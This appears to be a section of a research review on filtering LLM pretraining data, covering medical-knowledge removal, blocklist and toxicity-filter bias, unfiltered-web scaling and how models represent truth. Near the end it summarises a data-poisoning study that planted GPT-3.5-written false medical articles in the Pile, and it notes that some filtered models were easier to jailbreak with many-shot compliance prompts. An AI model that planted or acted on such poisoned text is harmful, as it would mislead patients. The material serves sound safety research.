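Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model only has to separate text it was trained on from text it wasn't. Medical terms are unfamiliar to it, which is a good enough signal for refusing. Toxic language is different because it mostly uses common words, which remain in harmless training text after filtering. Another of their tests supports this explanation. Simple classifiers applied to the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as with the unfiltered model. With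 token filtering, they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were missing from the training data. A developer probably could not train such a model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

Telling true statements from false ones is harder for a similar reason. The words in "insulin lowers blood sugar" and "insulin raises blood sugar" are all common in medical text, so a model trained on a lot of it can reject the false sentence only if it has learned what insulin does.

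*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured both abilities in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The models' internal activity separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones almost perfectly at every size, even though the models admitted ignorance in only two of 2,520 answers. The number of familiar athletes about whom a model was reliable rose from 0 to 19 of 42 as the models grew, but none of the tested statistics of internal activity tracked this rise. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true.

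Refusal training could therefore make a filtered model safer and more honest about its limits. It helps little with a misconception that appears often in the training data, because the model will treat it as familiar.

### What wrong labels do

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its verdicts at random, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. If a classifier is right 89% of the time and a share r of its verdicts is flipped, then

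error rate = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

Flipping a verdict usually makes a right one wrong but occasionally corrects a mistake, so flipping 5% of the verdicts raises the error rate from 11% to 14.9%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the error rate was high.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found the same sensitivity in a simpler setting. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. The filter lost much of its effect when it missed even a few of them.

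Their alternative to filtering reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. During training, stories labelled as Spanish can change only that part, which the developer then sets to zero. Unlabelled Spanish stories also tend to change mostly the reserved part, so deleting it removes some of what the model learned from them. At every labelling error rate above zero, this method removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did, though the model's English was somewhat worse. In a larger experiment on Wikipedia, targeting biology, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. It would probably be less useful against falsehoods, since true and false sentences about insulin have too much in common for a network to store them separately.

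A developer with a poor classifier can also lower the threshold for removing a token. Suppose a high threshold removes 80% of medical tokens and 5% of the others, and a low one removes 99% and 40%. The low threshold leaves a twentieth as many medical tokens and still keeps 60% of the others. A large enough model may still learn most other subjects from those, because larger models need fewer examples. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as the models grew, but it also reduced performance on everything else.

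Coarse labels harmed the classifiers less than random errors did. When the researchers gave each token the label of its whole sentence or document, the token classifiers were only slightly worse. A token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels outperformed that classifier, but a document classifier trained this way did worse than the one that supplied its labels. A token classifier gets hundreds of examples from each page, so many individual mistakes can average out.

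Random flips are a mild test in one respect, because they spread the errors across all topics. A real classifier with the same average error rate might miss nearly all the text about one disease, and the model would then learn about that disease normally.

Filtering may also stop getting more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford point out that sufficiently capable models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

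### Training against the removed text

A filter normally discards the documents it removes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of them to train the model against the unwanted subject. They also studied medicine, using FineWeb-Edu and models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters.

They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. The cut was deliberately broad. On test documents, it caught 99% of the medical ones, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, which made up 5% of the original corpus. That step used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the token that actually follows less probable.

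To measure the effect, the researchers trained each finished model further on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the number of tokens this took, as a multiple of the number needed after document filtering alone.

| Model size | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
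|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

Suppression during training made medicine much harder to relearn, and its advantage grew with model size. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and heavier token removal for the largest models.

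Token removal has a smaller advantage over document filtering here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Their figures imply that relearning took nearly nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering, compared with 2.16 times in the table. Rathi and Radford's models were larger, and Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was unusually broad, so part of token removal's advantage may depend on how much text the document filter removes.

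Suppression increased training compute by about 2% and memory use by a third to a half. The training software needs the extra memory to keep a second set of running statistics for the reversed steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used one set for both ordinary and reversed steps, the model's performance on biology fell far more.

Some damage to biology remained even with separate statistics. In the largest model, loss on the correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher than in the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 higher after document filtering alone and 1.01 higher after token removal. In the smallest model, the increase was 1.01, compared with 0.49 after document filtering alone. Labelling errors also do more harm than in ordinary filtering, because the model trains against a biology page that the classifier wrongly selects for suppression, whereas ordinary filtering would only leave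 the page out.

Suppression would also be a poor way to correct false statements. The PretrainRL experiments showed that making a falsehood less likely doesn't by itself teach a model the truth.

The evidence for suppression comes from one subject and from models of at most 1.03 billion parameters, each trained from scratch only once. With further training, every filtered model regained the unfiltered model's ability to predict medical papers. For the largest suppressed model this took 2.09 million tokens, about as much text as 300 research papers of 7,000 tokens each and equal to 0.01% of its original training data. But when the filtered models with 521 million parameters first matched the unfiltered model on the papers, they all still had a higher loss than it did on the correct answers to medical questions.

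## Wanted text lost to filters: C4, toxicity filters and the unfiltered web

Rathi and Radford could measure the losses from their medical filter because they knew to look for them in biology. Developers who clean a whole web corpus have no obvious place to look, since the good text they lose could be about anything. An early search for such losses examined C4, the web dataset whose rules also removed lines without closing punctuation.

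### C4's list of forbidden words

C4 comes from a snapshot of Common Crawl taken in April 2019. One of its rules removed every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list, originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without its blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were, on average, more than three times as long as those kept. A single match was enough to remove a page, and longer pages have more chances to contain one.

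The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, health, law or politics. Among pages containing the identity terms they checked, those mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample and judged 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The list correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage law.

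Dodge and colleagues also labelled each page by variety of English, using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

These rates depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled as that dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The 42% is therefore a rate for a mixture of real dialect, song lyrics and spam, and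 may overstate or understate the loss of ordinary writing.

The dialect is rare in C4 mainly because of what Common Crawl collects and C4's rules other than the word list, which included discarding any page that a language detector was less than 99% sure was English. Pages with this label made up 0.07% of the finished dataset, and would have made up only 0.11% without the word list.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against word lists altogether, because they can remove harmless pages that contain a listed word and miss hateful pages that contain none. Even the much more technical blocklist in Deep Ignorance flagged an article about a basketball tournament.

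### Whether newer filters repeat the pattern

A filter that reads whole sentences should be able to tell a marriage law from pornography, but it may still score some kinds of writing lower than others. Deas and colleagues tested 16 more recent filters for language, toxicity and quality, including FineWeb-Edu's classifier and methods that prompt an LLM to grade a page. On web pages, 13 of the 16 gave African American English lower average scores than the English associated with White Americans.

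Lower average scores don't show how many pages each filter would remove, which depends on the threshold. The pages also differed in length as well as dialect, with those in White-aligned English about one and a half times as long. When the researchers tested African American English from three sources, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation, which are rare on the web, higher than song lyrics and tweets, so the type of text matters too.

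The difference is larger in the finished datasets. Pages labelled African American English made up about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, so such a page was roughly a thirtieth as likely as the average page to pass the filter. FineWeb-Edu's developers wanted school-level teaching material, so the filter worked as intended when it rejected lyrics and forum posts. A developer who wants a chatbot to understand people who write in African American English would need to get that text elsewhere.

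Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of people instead. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from a 2024 crawl and matched the names to Wikidata, which gave each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes African Americans and other minorities in Western countries as well as people from formerly colonised countries. They ran seven filters on the text that mentioned these people. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

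| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| HateBase, a list of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
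| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and two of the toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at clearly higher rates than mentions of men, while the difference with Perspective was negligible. Part of the gap is intended, because the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, but the filtering still changes which women appear in the training data.

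The last two filters, which measure quality, removed more mentions of men and were poor at removing toxic text. The filter based on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, so filtering raised the share of flagged sentences by about a quarter. Developers should check whether a quality filter also cleans up a corpus in other ways before relying on it to do so.

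The toxicity classifiers also often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. A developer who chooses a toxicity filter therefore also chooses a definition of toxicity, even if they don't state it.

### Why removing toxic text can backfire

Developers remove toxic text, such as insults, threats and hate speech, so that a model won't produce it. But according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide* (2024) that removing toxic text from the pretraining data made models worse at identifying it. This matters for a model that has to moderate a forum or notice that a user is being abused.

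A likely reason is that much toxic language uses ordinary words. "Go back to where you came from" contains no word that would be on a blocklist, and it could be useful advice to a lost hiker. A model learns to tell hostile uses from harmless ones by predicting the surrounding text, since hostile uses tend to appear among other insults, angry replies or a moderator's warning. If a filter removes most hostile exchanges, the model has far fewer examples to learn this from.

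The same distinction may help developers change the model's behaviour later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues that pretraining on toxic data gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove after pretraining. Safety training can then discourage toxicity without first having to teach the model what it is.

Filtering also gave mixed results against people who try to make a model misbehave. That paper and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) both tested models that were trained on data filtered to remove toxic or otherwise harmful text and then given safety training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, in both papers these models were sometimes easier to trick with certain prompts than models with the same kind of safety training but unfiltered pretraining data.

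O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful finetuning better than the unfiltered ones. The filtered versions were also vulnerable to prompts containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which can lead a model to continue the pattern.

Toxicity filters may still reduce the insults a model produces in ordinary conversation, which is what many developers want. The findings concern recognising toxic text and resisting deliberate attacks, and the removed text seems to have helped with both.

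### Whether a misconception is more like a fact or a tendency

The toxicity results fit O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on general tendencies, which they call propensities. A model can learn from any helpful conversation to comply with requests, and it can assemble an insult from words it learned elsewhere.

They present this as speculation, and the experiments behind it differ in their models, filters and measures of success as well as their targets. A more direct test would make two filtered versions of one corpus, one with a subject removed and the other with a tendency removed, cutting the same amount of text from each. Researchers could then train a model on each version and compare how much further training each model needed to regain the missing knowledge or tendency.

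If the distinction holds, popular misconceptions are hard to filter out. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is as specific as a scientific fact, but it could appear in self-help books, film reviews, advertisements and jokes. If 20,000 pages in a corpus repeat it and a filter removes 95% of them, the remaining 1,000 may well be enough to teach a model the claim, since the models in *LMEnt* learned some facts that occurred ten times or fewer. If a false rumour about a village mayor appeared on 20 pages, the same filter would leave one. The filter would therefore work best on obscure falsehoods, which a model is less likely to learn even without filtering.

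A weapons filter can make up for the documents it misses by removing a wide range of related material. Removing most neuroscience would remove more copies of the 10% claim, but also the evidence against it. A truth filter therefore has to be more precise than a weapons filter, even though its target is harder to recognise.

Other falsehoods come from a model's general tendencies, which may include explaining events as conspiracies, agreeing with whatever the user believes, or giving a confident answer even when it has no basis for one. Deleting false pages would probably do little to prevent these errors, or invented answers like the one that blamed botulism on bullying.

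The toxicity results also raise the worry that a model trained without misconceptions would be worse at rejecting them. This seems less serious for the claim that people use only 10% of their brains than for insults. A model that has learned how the brain works could reject that claim the first time a user brings it up, but to recognise a coded insult it has to know how people use the phrase. The model would still lack useful knowledge about the misconception, such as how common it is and why people believe it. This is an inference, because the toxicity experiments don't measure how models respond to false claims.

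### Training on the whole web

Every filter discards text that a model might have learned from. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a developer with enough computing power should filter at all. Their title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simpler methods that make better use of more computing power tend to outperform methods built on human expertise.

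No university can train on all of Common Crawl, so they worked with a miniature version. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, applied five filters to it, and trained a series of models on each result. The filters kept these amounts:

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
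| No excessive repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

For this comparison, the researchers trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 100 billion tokens, so many were trained on the same text repeatedly. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but it gave the best results when models with at least 330 million parameters were trained with enough compute. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on the text kept by the first four filters.

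This is partly because each repetition of a text in training helps a model less. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which is very few for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough. The unfiltered sample also gave better results than the English-only one, even though all the tests were in English.

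The researchers then added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and additional web pages with their words in random order, to see how much a model could tolerate. The random strings did little harm to large models, and the shuffled pages eventually helped them. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "France", so it provides some evidence that the two are connected.

They also offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. The model has to perform several tasks, each with its own kind of input, and has a limited number of internal dimensions to store them in. If it has enough dimensions, it can store a useless task separately without harming the useful ones, but otherwise the tasks compete for space and its predictions get worse.

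### The budget at which filtering stops helping

To estimate when filtering would stop helping at full scale, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered and RefinedWeb text with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. With larger samples, it took disproportionately more training before the unfiltered text produced the better model. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample but about ten through the 10-billion-token one.

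From this trend they project that the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The projection extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, and it covers only one filter, so the true figure could be quite different.

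The case for filtering remains strong at ordinary computing budgets, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to matter as long as computing is scarce. The FineWeb-Edu test models, for example, trained on far less text than the filter had kept, so the model given filtered text never ran out of it and lost nothing by skipping the rest. At that scale a developer is choosing which text to train on first, while a developer with enough computing to train on all the good text several times has to decide whether to repeat it or move on to worse text.

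The budget argument applies only to filters meant to improve a model's general abilities. It doesn't help a developer who wants to keep knowledge of bioweapons out of a model, since a larger model trained longer on the whole web would learn more about them.

### What the unfiltered-web result leaves open about truth

Mohri and colleagues did not test whether their models' answers were true. They mainly measured loss, averaged over three English datasets. They also used three simple question sets, including science questions for schoolchildren. Those results followed roughly the same trends but were noisier.

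They did check whether Common Crawl contains many false statements. They searched it for pages matching exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini decide whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratio was similar for biology and medical genetics, and no page contradicted an answer about world religions.

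This is reassuring about textbook facts, but less so about misconceptions. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, which made pages easy to find, and exam questions about medical genetics rarely involve popular misconceptions. Pages about the claim that people use 10% of their brains could have a very different ratio.

The experiments with junk also give a reason to expect falsehoods to affect a model differently. A large model can learn to treat random strings separately because they are recognizably random. It can't do this at the start of a document, where there is no earlier text to use, and there the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage over the model trained without them. A false sentence about insulin looks like a true one, so it poses the same problem throughout a document. The mathematical model of separate tasks doesn't cover this case because it assumes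 that the inputs can be told apart.

Mohri and colleagues accept this limit. They expect a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen to learn exactly that. In an appendix they work out when a filter would help, assuming that a large model gives each answer in proportion to how often it appears in similar training examples. If p is the share of those examples with the right answer, then after filtering

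share with the right answer = p / (p + (1 − p) × w / r)

where w is the fraction of the wrong examples that the filter keeps and r is the fraction of the right ones. The filter helps whenever w is smaller than r. Some invented cases show how much the starting point matters:

| Right answers before | Wrong examples kept | Right examples kept | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 20% | 95% | 98% |
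| 30% | 20% | 95% | 67% |
| 30% | 95% | 60% | 21% |

The first row starts from about the same ratio as the astronomy pages, so the filter can improve it only a little. The second row covers a popular misconception, and the same filter makes the right answer the most likely one. In the last row, the judge marks the misconception as correct, so it removes a larger share of the corrections than of the errors.

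The formula also shows how an aggressive filter can make answers worse even if it removes true and false pages at the same rate. A filter that removes 99% of a corpus may discard nearly every page with the right answer to an obscure question and leave the model to learn from a few wrong pages that happen to survive. A word list that removes pages on sexual health creates this risk for medical questions, even if few of those pages were false.

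### Text about AI itself

Some AI safety researchers have considered filtering out text about AI. They worry that a model learns how AI systems behave from novels, news reports and research papers in which such systems deceive or harm people, and then behaves the same way. They would remove this text to change how the model tends to behave, even if the text is accurate.

In 2026, researchers working on alignment pretraining, which tries to improve a model's behaviour through its pretraining data, said they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussions of misaligned AI. A model trained without these discussions would probably understand AI much less well. It would be less useful for safety research and give worse advice to policymakers and members of the public who asked about the risks.

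They found it much more effective to add more examples of AI systems behaving well, which even improved results on personality tests far removed from the added material. They were also interested in leaving all the information about AI in the corpus while using special markers in training to tie the model to a separate character. The model could then know about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, without imitating HAL. Another researcher agreed that this should be possible in theory but doubted that a model's character could be separated so cleanly from what it had read, and was more supportive of adding good examples.

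Adding text avoids the losses that filtering causes, but it still changes the balance of the corpus. If a model reads thousands of extra stories about trustworthy AI, it may behave better but also overestimate how trustworthy AI systems are. A developer would need to test both its behaviour and its answers to factual questions about AI, because one could improve while the other gets worse.

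## When true and false answers share a corpus

Mohri and colleagues' formula for when a filter helps assumes that a large model gives each answer about as often as similar training text does. If so, training does not favour true answers, and any preference for them has to come from the filter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a similar assumption on a small scale. He trained models from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems, then measured which solutions the models gave higher probability.

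### One problem with two answers

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each worked out in steps. Every problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contain random errors in some corpora and coherent errors in others.

The expression 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error changes a step to something plausible but wrong, giving 2x + 11, for example, and the next problem gets an unrelated mistake. A coherent error applies one false rule to every problem of the same type. If the rule is that a × (b + c) equals a × b + c, the answer becomes 2x + 5, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the wrong answer to the next problem too. Misremembered dates on the web are mostly like random errors, while a popular misconception is more like a coherent one because many pages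 give the same false answer.

One test compares the probability a trained model gives the correct solution with the probability it gives a particular wrong one. Krestnikov used this test in an earlier version of the paper, but now argues that it exaggerates the model's preference for correct solutions. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct and that the rest each contain one of ten equally common mistakes. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each mistake 5%. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single mistake, even though the wrong solutions together also have a probability of 50%.

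He therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

The sum covers every wrong solution that his software could have generated for the problem, 12 on average. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its corpus scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. A share of 50% therefore means no preference between correct and wrong solutions. The measure requires a complete list of the possible wrong answers, which is easy to make for generated mathematics but nearly impossible for ordinary prose.

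### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The table shows the correct solution's average share on the main corpus. The last column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions are equally long.

| Model size | Random errors | Coherent errors | Coherent errors, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
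| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest of these models only modestly favoured the correct solution. The correct solution's share was 59.0%, but it would have been 77.6% if Krestnikov had compared it with only the one wrong solution in the corpus.

The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. Small models also give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't indicate a preference for wrong ones. The correct solution's share was only 64.1% for a model with 3.5 million parameters even when it trained on a related corpus without errors, compared with 99.7% for a model with 86 million. On a second corpus, which didn't pair a right and a wrong solution to each problem, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million, so the size at which it appears depends on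 the data.

With coherent errors, no preference for the correct solution appeared at any size. The shares were slightly below 50%, partly because the false rules produced shorter solutions, and shorter text tends to be more probable. About half of the shortfall disappeared when the solutions were equally long.

Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions to 500 problems. At 86 million parameters, the models trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. The gap is partly because random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one even when its probability is below 50%, which still helps a user who sees only one answer.

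One false rule, however, did worse than the truth. It added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. The correct solution's share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a falsehood will do as well as the truth. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

How predictable the errors are seems to matter more. In another set of experiments, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov varied the rule for choosing the corpus's wrong answers but scored the models against the same list of possible errors. When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. It fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts was added to the correct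 product to make the wrong answer, a pattern a model can learn. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 50%.

In the 474-million-parameter models trained with the one-digit pattern, the correct solution was still nearly twice as probable as the wrong solution that the pattern selected, so these results don't show that the models came to favour the false answers. The lower share may partly reflect less confidence in the arithmetic. Krestnikov did not keep the measurements needed to separate the two explanations.

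He has also withdrawn the first version's claims that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe, that they favour coherent errors over the truth, and that a preference for the truth appears in models of every size. The main evidence for the first claim came from corpora that mixed several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the share of problems on which the correct solution beat a wrong one from 47.0% to 79.1%. But the correct solution's share of the total probability hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule had only divided the wrong answers' share among more answers. The idea in the title, that models favour truth because it compresses better, therefore remains a motivation for the work and not a finding.

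Most of the evidence concerns generated mathematics, and all the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, altering names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When he replaced each name consistently, such as by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", models trained on an equal mix of originals and altered copies preferred the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

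Real misconceptions usually conflict with other text. A page claiming that insulin raises blood sugar, for example, contradicts much other text about diabetes, which could help a model reject the claim. Krestnikov tested a related idea by adding checks to the problems that connected the false answers to other calculations. The correct solution then won 70.9% of comparisons in the smallest models, against 47.2% without the checks. He used only the comparison that can exaggerate results, so this is weak evidence that contradictions elsewhere in a corpus may help.

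### What a filter does to the balance

When a false answer is consistent, its frequency in the corpus strongly affects whether a model assigns it a higher probability than the correct answer. When 40% of the solutions were correct and 60% followed the false rule, Krestnikov's smallest models assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. When only 20% were correct, this rose to 90%.

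Random errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct one a probability of 20%. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1%, more than twice the average for the four errors.

A filter changes how often true and false answers appear in the data before a model is trained on it. Suppose 100 pages answer a question, 40 correctly and 60 with the same misconception. If a model gives each answer as often as it appears in the training data, then without filtering it will repeat the misconception 60% of the time.

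| Filter | True copies left | False copies left | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Removes 80% of the false copies and 10% of the true ones | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Shares the misconception, and removes 10% of the false copies and 50% of the true ones | 20 | 54 | 27% |

A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer would be wrong before filtering, right after filtering with the better judge, and still wrong after filtering with the other. It answers correctly only if true copies are in the majority, so a judge that removes 10% of the true copies must remove more than 40% of the false ones. If the judge removed only 30% of the false ones, the proportion of true copies would rise, but the chatbot's answer would still be wrong.

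Now suppose the 60 false pages give 20 different wrong answers, three pages each. The correct answer, with 40 pages, is then by far the most common, so a model will probably give it without any filter. A judge trained on similar pages will probably give it too.

This suggests that filters help least where the judge and the corpus make the same mistake. A widespread misconception does more damage if left in the corpus than scattered errors do, and the judge is more likely to share it. Coordinated state media can create such misconceptions on purpose by repeating false claims. The conclusion about filters is an inference from Krestnikov's results and the arithmetic above. Testing it would require training models on a corpus filtered by a judge with a known misconception.

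### How a model could learn to represent truth

A model can also learn from the text around a claim. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is probably more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. If a model recognises the first claim as false, it can better predict what comes next, so training rewards it for keeping track of whether a text has been truthful so far.

A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. Earlier research found that in many LLMs, a weighted sum of those numbers separates true statements from false ones, often with the same weights for different subjects. Researchers call this a linear truth encoding. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that a model could acquire one because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false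 ones.

Their evidence from real text is weak. They used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as having certainly happened, certainly not happened, or something in between. Of the events labelled as certain either way, only 2.1% had not happened, but cases where neither of two events from the same article had happened were about twice as common as chance would predict. However, a statement about an event that did not happen can still be true. An accurate report about a cancelled summit may list several meetings that never took place. The clustering of such events is therefore only loosely related to whether lies or mistakes cluster.

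The researchers tested the mechanism in a very small model. Each training example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". Either both attributes were correct or the researchers had chosen both at random. The model could therefore use an error in the first pair to predict that the second attribute would be random too.

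If a fraction ρ of the examples is true and there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is reading reduces the model's average loss on the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ × log₂(ρ) − (1 − ρ) × log₂(1 − ρ)

This benefit is one bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. In the experiment, 0.08 bits was still enough for the model to learn to represent whether the first pair was true. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage it confidently predicted the correct attribute even after a false statement. The representation of truth began to form only after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after a false statement.

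The model does this by comparing the attribute it has memorised with the one it reads. When the two match, parts of its internal signal cancel out, leaving a smaller signal than when they differ. The next step in the network rescales all signals to the same size. This amplifies what is left after a match, including the model's prediction of the next attribute, making the model more confident. The rescaling also makes true and false examples easy to separate with a weighted sum.

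The fully trained version of the model developed a truth encoding when 0.1% of the training examples were false, but not when all of them were true. A perfect truth filter might therefore remove the examples that teach a model to distinguish false statements from true ones. A real filter would probably leave enough false examples, though nobody knows what share a large model needs.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, an LLM from Meta that they had not trained. They showed it true or false sentences about which languages people speak, then measured the probability it gave the correct language in another such sentence. The correct answer was about 4.6 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in the model's middle and final layers.

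Ravfogel and colleagues then altered Llama's internal activity as it read. They calculated the average difference between its activity on true and on false sentences, and added three times that difference at one layer. The correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This suggests that Llama uses its encoding of truth to predict answers. The test covered one type of fact, and it doesn't show that Llama acquired the encoding in the same way as the small model. The researchers present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

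The proposal doesn't solve the problem of widespread misconceptions. In the small model, "true" means whatever attribute appears most often with a subject, and the false attributes are random. If most pages about insulin repeated the same mistake, the model would memorise it, and a correct page would look false. A truth encoding could help a model recognise unusual errors and rely less on the pages that contain them, but it offers less protection when most pages are wrong.

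### False medical text in a large corpus

The best-known experiment on false medical text used a much larger corpus. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false text where a developer is likely to collect it. They published the study in *Nature Medicine*, and AHRQ, a US health agency, summarized it in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

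The researchers altered the Pile, a public dataset for training LLMs. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the Pile's documents referred to these topics. They had GPT-3.5 write false articles, and at first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with these. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

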